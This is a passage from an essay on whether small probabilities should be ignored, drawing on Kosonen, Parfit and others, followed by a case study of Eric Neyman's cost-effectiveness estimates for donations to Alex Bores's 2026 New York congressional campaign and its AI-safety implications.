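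Kosonen asks what justifies sorting the possibilities by this one question. A less arbitrary method would be to group them by how good the results are compared with doing nothing, but that can lead to choosing an option that is never better and sometimes worse. In Kosonen's example, the cut-off is just above 2 percent, and humanity will last one billion years unless a space programme succeeds:

| | Chance of 2 billion years | Chance of 5 billion years | Expected billions of years after ignoring small chances |
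|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 3% | 2% | 1.03 |
| Programme 2 | 4% | 1% | 1.04 |

The programmes' results differ in only one event, which has a probability of 1 percent. In that event the first gives five billion years and the second gives two, so the first is at least as good whatever happens. But the rule drops the 2 percent chance of five billion years from the first programme and only a 1 percent chance from the second, so it ranks the second higher.

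A voter can avoid this result by keeping the three-way sorting, but then she needs a reason for it. The natural reason is that an individual should care about the difference she herself makes, but this is harder to defend when many people face the same choice.

### Reactors and road crossings

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit gave the best-known argument against ignoring small chances. He imagines that nuclear engineers ignore every chance of one in a million or less, and that each of the many components in a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any given day in a way that causes a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each, the engineers would take that chance 100,000 times a day and could expect a catastrophe about every ten days.

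Lewis makes a similar point about crossing the road in "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian". On his rough figures for Britain, a pedestrian who crosses once without looking has about an 8 in a million chance of injury. Buffon's and Daniel Bernoulli's cut-offs would both let her ignore that risk. But if she crossed one road a day without looking for 60 years, her chance of injury would be roughly 1 in 6. Lewis therefore relaxes his one-in-a-million threshold, so that a chance needs to reach it on at least one reasonable way of dividing up the risk, not on all of them.

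Defenders of cut-offs have an answer to both examples. Kosonen reports that Monton and Smith would evaluate similar choices together, so the pedestrian should apply the cut-off to the total risk from her lifelong habit, and the engineers should apply it to the total risk from the whole fleet of reactors. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* uses this idea against Greaves and MacAskill, who cited seatbelts and helmets as evidence that people take small chances seriously. People wear a seatbelt to reduce their overall risk of dying on the road, which doesn't show that they would make a large sacrifice for a single one-in-a-million chance.

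The answer succeeds against the reactor example, because Parfit showed that a small chance matters when people take it many times but left open whether it would matter if somebody took it once. Parfit also argued more directly that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that it is not irrational to think about the same chance of killing a million people. Many readers will agree, but Monton will not, because his rule applies whatever the stakes.

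A person who votes in fifteen presidential elections over her lifetime, with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding each, has a chance of about 1 in 670,000 of ever deciding one. That is still below the three older cut-offs. To reach them, she would have to count other people's votes together with her own.

### Groups that face the same choice

Condorcet's cut-off leads to the odd result that Wiblin warned of in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, where each member of a group should refuse what the group should accept. Under this rule, a swing-state voter with a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the winner should ignore that chance, but a hundred like-minded voters should vote because their combined chance is about 1 in 100,000. A reader of Wiblin's post added that the relevant group is much larger than 100, because it includes everybody who might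 join the cause.

Kosonen describes a case in which ignoring very small chances leads to disaster. An asteroid is heading for the Earth, and many operators each have a defence system with a tiny chance of hitting it. Firing has a small downside. Suppose there are three million systems, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If all the operators fire, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95 percent. But if every operator ignores one-in-a-million chances, each considers only the downside, so nobody fires and the asteroid hits.

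One reply to Thornley applies the same reasoning to AI safety. Ten thousand people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of averting catastrophe could together lower the risk by one percentage point. If each of them declines to act because acting on so small a chance seems foolish, the whole reduction is lost. The reply concedes that a group's decision about its resources is not quite the same as one member's decision about her own.

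Kosonen proposes in response that a person has to consider what everyone in her position could achieve, but points out that their separate chances add up to a larger one only if they are sufficiently independent. If a vast number of people all paid Pascal's mugger, the chance that any of them got the reward would be no higher than if one person paid, because he either has magical powers or he doesn't.

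Votes combine differently. If the other voters tie, any extra vote for X would decide the election, so the chance that somebody casts a decisive vote hardly rises as more of X's supporters turn out. But the chance that they change the winner together does rise. A group of 1,000 changes the result whenever X would otherwise have lost by fewer than 1,000 votes, which is about 1,000 times as likely as a tie. The test should therefore be how much a group changes by acting together, which can be large whether or not the individual chances are independent.

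AI safety work could resemble either the asteroid case or the mugger case. If each project has its own small chance of success, or adds a little to a shared defence, more people can reduce the risk further. But if all the work relies on one assumption that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, the total reduction in risk cannot exceed one in a million, however many people join. Adding up contributions therefore strengthens the case for the work only if there is independent reason to think the field as a whole can lower the risk.

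Even a group's chance of making a difference can fall below a strict cut-off. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion of spending would produce a 1 in 100,000 reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Kosonen regards this as too large to ignore, and it is above Condorcet's cut-off but below Buffon's. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent instead of Greaves and MacAskill's cautious 0.1 percent, the reduction is 1 in 2,000, which is above every cut-off in the table.

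Kosonen concludes that ignoring small chances doesn't undermine efforts to prevent catastrophes. If people should consider what the group can achieve, the group's chance of success is large enough to count. If they should consider only their own chances, ignoring those below a cut-off leads to disasters like the asteroid, which is a good reason to reject cut-offs altogether.

Under the group rule, an operator should fire if she is one of three million but not if hers is the only system on Earth, although her shot has the same one-in-a-million chance of hitting the asteroid either way. If she is alone and eight billion lives are at stake, firing saves an expected 8,000 of them. If she is one of three million and all the others fire too, one of them will probably hit the asteroid anyway, so her shot saves only about 400 in expectation. The group rule therefore requires her to fire only when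 her shot does less good. Kosonen raises a related difficulty about who belongs to the group. If it includes operators on distant planets defending their own worlds, whether this operator should fire depends on events she can't affect.

Anyone who thinks the lone operator should fire has already rejected the older cut-offs, without needing an argument about groups. But rejecting every cut-off means pursuing tiny chances whatever the odds, which brings back the problem of the mugger. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, find implausible results both in doing this and in ignoring tiny chances. A voter doesn't have to solve that paradox, because she can accept Monton's cut-off, or one a million times higher, and still count a chance of 1 in 10 million.

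She should also be wary of the feeling that one person's contribution is too small to matter. *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (2024) reports that people often think collective action is worthwhile but individual action is not, even when the expected ratio of costs to benefits is the same. This suggests that the feeling comes partly from comparing a small act with a large problem, so it is poor evidence for a cut-off.

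### Helping to cause a result

Some philosophers avoid the problem of small chances by denying that a vote has to be decisive to matter. When a candidate wins by 100,000 votes, the votes together decide the election even though no single vote does. According to Barnett, Alvin Goldman and Richard Tuck defend voting as a way to share in a winning effort.

Goldman compares votes to forces pushing on an object. Each force in the direction the object moves is a partial cause of the movement, even if the others would have been enough to move it. Tuck argues in *Free Riding* (2008) that the votes a candidate needs to win bring about her victory, and any further votes are superfluous. A supporter of a candidate who is likely to win therefore has a good chance of helping to elect her, even though the chance of casting the decisive vote is tiny.

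Kosonen discusses a related account by the philosopher Julia Nefsky, which limits this reason to cases where the outcome could go either way, where it depends partly on whether enough people act, and where nobody can be sure that enough will. Under these conditions, a vote can help to prevent a bad result even if it almost certainly won't decide the election. It is unclear whether Nefsky would say the same of the asteroid, since each operator's shot hits or misses regardless of what the others do.

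These accounts give a person a reason to take part. Someone who wants to be among the people who elected a good government, or who kept AI from causing a disaster, can achieve that even if the outcome would have been the same without them. The accounts also explain why it makes sense to thank all the volunteers after a landslide.

But they don't measure how much good one more person does. In an election with a million voters, where 500,001 votes are enough to win, we can apply Tuck's idea to the votes in the order officials count them. If X is certain to get 700,000 votes, a supporter has about a 71 percent chance of being among the first 500,001. If the race is close and X has an even chance of winning, a supporter's chance of helping to elect her is only about 50 percent. By this measure, a vote contributes more when X is certain to win, even though one vote more or fewer would not change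 the result.

Dividing the credit equally doesn't solve the problem. In another of Parfit's examples, flood water has trapped 100 miners, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. I could be the fourth, but if I go elsewhere, a fifth person will take my place, and I can save ten other people by myself. I should save the ten, because the miners will survive whether or not I join. Counting equal shares would send me to the miners instead, since my share of that rescue would be 25 lives. A researcher who could join a well-staffed AI safety team faces the same choice if an equally good candidate would otherwise take the job and she could do useful work elsewhere that nobody else will do.

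## Donations to Alex Bores's congressional campaign as a test

A political donation, like a vote, may change who wins an election, and the winner may then lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. In October 2025, Eric Neyman estimated both effects for donations to Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress in New York. Neyman had earlier calculated voters' chances of casting the decisive vote in the 2024 presidential election, including the figure of 1 in 3.4 million for Pennsylvania.

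Bores, a state assemblyman with a master's degree in computer science, sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. The governor signed a modified version in December 2025. Bores was running in the 12th congressional district, a part of Manhattan so Democratic that the party's June 2026 primary would in effect decide the seat. Neyman considered the campaign one of the best opportunities he had seen for reducing existential risk, and planned to give $7,000, the legal maximum.

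### From dollars to a seat

Neyman assumed that the campaign could win one more vote for every $300 it spent on advertising. He started from a rule of thumb of $100 per vote for primaries with little media attention. He based that figure on experts' casual remarks and his own sense of past races, then tripled it because he expected this race to be well funded and advertising in New York is expensive. He guessed that an extra vote in a close general election might cost $2,500 in television advertising, since most voters in such elections will support their party whatever ads they see.

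At $300 each, 1,000 votes cost $300,000. To estimate roughly how likely they were to change the winner, Neyman assumed that the winner's margin was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a margin under one point. He then multiplied by 2/3, the chance that Bores would be one of the top two out of three serious candidates, and by 1/2, the chance that he would narrowly lose rather than win, to get 1 in 90.

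A more detailed model of the candidates' vote shares raised this to 1.45 percent. Neyman expected about 90,000 votes, so 1,000 votes were slightly more than one percentage point, and the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 was about 1.6 percent. That is 1 in 62,500 for each extra vote, or 1.4 times the one-in-n baseline, so each vote gained through donations has quite ordinary odds of being decisive.

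Spending $300,000 for 1.6 percentage points works out at about $190,000 per point. But early donations also help a campaign win endorsements and discourage rivals. Political operatives told Neyman that this made early money two to four times as valuable. He used the lower end, because operatives benefit from persuading people to give at once, and chose 2.5 for the day Bores announced his campaign and 2 for the rest of 2025. He also took off 10 percent in case the donations provoked more spending against Bores. The cost of raising Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point was then

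launch day: $190,000 / 2.5 × 10/9 ≈ $85,000

later in 2025: $190,000 / 2 × 10/9 ≈ $105,000

### From a seat to a lower risk

Neyman thought that Bores's election would lower existential risk by about 1 in 5,000, or two basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point). He multiplied four numbers:

5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%

The 5 percent is Neyman's estimate of how much lower the risk would be if the US government's decisions on AI were generally wise instead of generally unwise. He gave Congress a tenth of the government's importance and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2 percent better on AI. He doubled the result because Bores might later have more influence in another post. For example, he gave Bores a 4 percent chance each of becoming a senator and of reaching the cabinet.

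At $85,000 per percentage point, an entire election would cost $8.5 million, though spending that much wouldn't guarantee victory because the price applies only to the next few dollars donated. Dividing $8.5 million by two basis points gives roughly $4 million per basis point on launch day, rising to $5 million later in the year. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumptions about AI safety spending imply $10 billion per basis point, about 2,000 times the later figure.

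The estimate contains little data:

| Link | Neyman's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more vote | $300 | Rule of thumb, tripled for New York |
| Votes cast in the primary | 90,000 | Turnout in recent primaries |
| Chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes | 1.6% | Model with guessed vote shares |
| Extra value of early money | 2 to 2.5 times | Operatives' opinions |
| Loss from opponents' response | 10% | Mostly guesswork |
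| Effect of wise government on the risk | 5 points | Judgment |
| Congress's share of that effect | 10% | Judgment |
| Bores's improvement to Congress | 2% | Judgment |
| Influence in later posts | Doubles the total | Judgment |

Even the turnout figure was somewhat uncertain. About 90,000 people voted in each of the district's primaries in 2020, 2022 and 2024, but only 45,000 in 2018 and 17,000 in 2016.

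The estimate that Bores would make Congress 2 percent better is especially important. Congress has 535 voting members, so Neyman was giving one newcomer more than ten times an equal share of its influence on AI. He did so because he thought that Bores might be the only member to make AI safety a priority, and that a determined representative could get $1 billion for it into a federal budget of $7 trillion.

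However, the value of electing Bores depends on how much more he would lower the risk than whoever would win instead. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, reported that his main rival, Micah Lasher, had also supported the RAISE Act. Brad Carson, whose political committee was spending millions to elect Bores, called Lasher "very good on AI issues too" and said, "We win either way." If Lasher would do half as much as Bores to lower the risk, electing Bores is worth one basis point, not two. One of Neyman's readers also worried that Bores's enthusiasm for innovation might lead him to oppose a ban on the most advanced AI. Such opposition would reduce the figure further.

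### Dickens's check

In November 2025, Michael Dickens rebuilt the first half of the calculation, which estimates how much donations raise the chance of winning. He found its structure very reasonable and kept nearly all of it. After spending fifteen minutes looking through studies of campaign spending, he also thought $100 per vote was plausible for an ordinary race and $300 per vote for New York.

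Dickens's main change was to replace most of Neyman's single figures with ranges. His middle range for the cost of a vote spanned a factor of ten. He concluded that the cost of one percentage point had an even chance of lying between $36,000 and $380,000. From what Neyman had written about his own uncertainty, Dickens inferred a range of about $49,000 to $210,000 for the same period. Dickens therefore kept Neyman's method but found the answer considerably less certain than Neyman had thought.

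The cost of a vote contributed most to that uncertainty. The value of early money and the discount for opponents' spending contributed the next most, and Dickens described both as completely made up. He suspected that the 10 percent discount was too small but had no evidence for a better figure.

Using Neyman's figure of two basis points, Dickens's range becomes $1.8 million to $19 million per basis point. That range leaves out the uncertainty about what Bores would achieve in office, which Dickens expected to be much harder to estimate and didn't model.

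### The chance in spring 2026

Neyman revised his figures two months before the primary, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. He had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20 to 30 percent, but he now thought that a $3,500 donation, the most a person could give for the primary, would gain about five votes rather than the twelve he had expected in October. Five votes would raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points.

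When a reader pointed out that the October estimate implied more than 0.04 points, Neyman explained that the value of a donation had fallen mostly because donations no longer helped to show the campaign's early strength. Heavier spending had also lowered the value by a factor of about 2.5, while a closer race had raised it by a factor of about 1.5.

The table combines both sets of figures with his original estimate of two basis points. The last row counts only the eight billion people alive today.

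| Effect of giving $3,500 | Launch day, October 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes gained through advertising | 12 | 5 |
| Increase in Bores's chance of winning | 0.04 points | 0.01 points |
| Chance of averting a catastrophe | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 50 million |
| Cost per basis point | $4 million | $17 million |
| Expected lives saved | 660 | 160 |

In spring, the donor had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing who won, and a change of winner lowered the risk by 1 in 5,000. Multiplying these gives 1 in 50 million, close to the average voter's chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. By then Neyman thought a Bores victory would do more good than he had first supposed, so his own figure would have been somewhat higher, though he gave no new number for the benefit.

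At $5,000 per life, a health charity would save 0.7 lives with the same $3,500. The donation to Bores therefore looks better even if Neyman overestimated its effect by a factor of 200. But if each of the four numbers multiplied to get the two basis points were four times too high, the product would be 256 times too high, and the health charity would save more of the people alive today.

The election half of the estimate is easier to check. Neyman's spring figures imply that each extra vote has about a 1 in 45,000 chance of changing the winner. In mid-May, an Emerson College poll put Lasher at 22 percent and Bores at 20, with 32 percent undecided. If we ignore the other candidates and assume that the margin follows a bell curve centred on a two-point Lasher lead, with a standard deviation of ten points, the chance among 90,000 voters is about 1 in 23,000. The two figures differ by a factor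 of about two, as election forecasts often do.

People could also give time. Neyman guessed that phoning strangers or knocking on doors would gain one vote for every five to ten hours, while talking to acquaintances in the district might gain one an hour. At that rate, someone who knew enough people there could gain as many votes in about five hours as a $3,500 donation would.

For some donors, the risk to their careers mattered more than the money. American political donations are public, and Neyman feared that a federal administration might refuse to hire people who had given to Democrats. He estimated a 10 percent chance that a donation would keep a technical researcher from getting a government job she wanted, and a 20 percent chance for a policy researcher. If either would do 3 percent as much good in government as Bores would do in Congress, a technical researcher with a 10 percent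 chance of wanting such a job would face an expected loss equal to 0.03 percentage points of Bores's chance of winning. A $7,000 donation on launch day raised that chance by about 0.08 points, so it was still worth making. For a policy researcher with an even chance of wanting a government job, the expected loss would be 0.3 points, which outweighs the gain from donating.

One reader thought this fear overblown because nobody looks up other people's donations. Another answered that the federal government is not like other employers.

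### Money on both sides

Much of the spending in the race came from super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with a candidate. One of them, Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and some of its investors, made Bores its main target in November 2025. Brown and colleagues report that it had spent $7.6 million against him by mid-June. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen had pledged another $3.5 million. Anthropic had stipulated that its donation to a nonprofit linked to one of these groups, Public First, not be used for election work.

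Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal records to add up the spending by Leading the Future and Public First. The two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, out of $50.7 million across all the year's primaries. By 3 June, Bores's own campaign had raised only $3.7 million and Lasher's $2.6 million, though former mayor Michael Bloomberg had promised to spend $5 million supporting Lasher.

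A donation can lose value by provoking an opponent to spend more. Even if it doesn't, the opponent's spending may leave fewer voters whom another advertisement could persuade.

Neyman's 10 percent discount covered the spending that a donation provokes. He imagined that Bores raised an extra $1 million on launch day. He thought there was an 80 percent chance that a super PAC would join the race in any case, and that it would then spend about $300,000 more in response. There was another 5 percent chance that the extra million would draw in a super PAC that would otherwise have stayed out, and that it would spend $2 million. He counted a super PAC's dollar as a quarter as effective as an early donation, so the expected response would cancel

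(0.8 × $300,000 + 0.05 × $2 million) / 4 = $85,000

of the extra million, or 8.5 percent, which he rounded up. On these assumptions, a donation would have to provoke four times its own size in hostile spending before it did no good.

The $7.6 million that Leading the Future spent doesn't show that the discount was too low. The group was angry about Bores's legislation and might have spent as much if he had raised far less. To test the discount, we would need to know how much more the group spent because of each extra dollar he received.

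Money that individual donors did nothing to attract had the larger effect. As spending on the race grew, Neyman cut the number of votes he expected from a donation by more than half. Spending by either side lowered that number, because an advertisement for Bores has less effect on a voter who has already seen twenty others, even if half of those also supported him.

The attacks may nevertheless have helped Bores. They brought him national news coverage as the candidate whom AI billionaires wanted to stop, and Neyman thought they had raised his chance of winning. They also brought in money on his side, since Larsen said his decision to get involved "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats". Neyman thought Leading the Future mainly wanted to take the credit if Bores lost, so that other politicians would be afraid to support AI regulation, and that lowering his chances was secondary.

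### The result of the primary

Lasher won the primary on 23 June. The Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026) reported that he led Bores 39 percent to 35 with 85 percent of the vote counted. Those shares hardly changed in the full count, which Lasher won by 41,940 to 37,637, a margin of 4,303 votes out of 107,890.

Bores's defeat is no evidence that donating to him was a mistake. Neyman had expected him to lose, at odds of 4 to 1 in October and 7 to 3 in spring. The case for donating depended on the 1.6 percent chance of a loss by fewer than 1,000 votes, and a single election is very weak evidence about a chance that small. If a sceptic had put it at 0.16 percent, the sceptic would have given a 99.84 percent chance that no such narrow loss would occur, compared with Neyman's 98.4 percent. Somebody who had thought the two equally likely to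 be right should now favour the sceptic by only 50.4 percent to 49.6.

The size of the margin is more informative. Neyman's simple model treated every margin from 0 to 30 points as equally likely, so a result near four points was not unusual. A forecaster who had used a range of 0 to 10 points would have given three times the probability both to such a result and to a very close finish. The margin therefore slightly favours people who expected a tighter race, for whom a donation was worth more than in Neyman's model. But turnout was also higher, and with 108,000 voters instead of 90,000, each vote was about a sixth less likely to change the winner.

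The margin was also too large for any ordinary donor to have decided the outcome. If $3,500 gained five votes, Bores would have needed about 860 more donations of that size, or $3 million, to close the gap. He would probably have needed more, because each additional dollar gains fewer votes. Donors could not have known this in April, just as voters don't know the count when they vote.

Other parts of the estimate remain untested. The result can't show how many votes a dollar gained, because nobody knows how Bores would have done with less money. Randomised experiments that vary how much advertising voters see could measure how many votes a dollar gains. Because he lost, nobody will observe what he would have done in Congress.

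Neyman expected politicians to draw very different lessons from Bores winning by 1 percent and losing by 1 percent, although the two results would be almost the same evidence about Leading the Future's power. In April, people who worked on AI policy in Washington had told him that advisers were warning members of Congress not to support AI safety, for fear of attack. A win for Bores would have made Leading the Future look much weaker, and Neyman counted this among the main benefits of electing him.

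Some of that benefit may have come even though Bores lost. Sledge found that the AI super PACs became much more cautious after the primaries, as public anger grew over data centres and the threat to jobs. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. If politicians came to fear Leading the Future less anyway, a win would have changed less than Neyman supposed, and each donation had a smaller expected effect on the risk.
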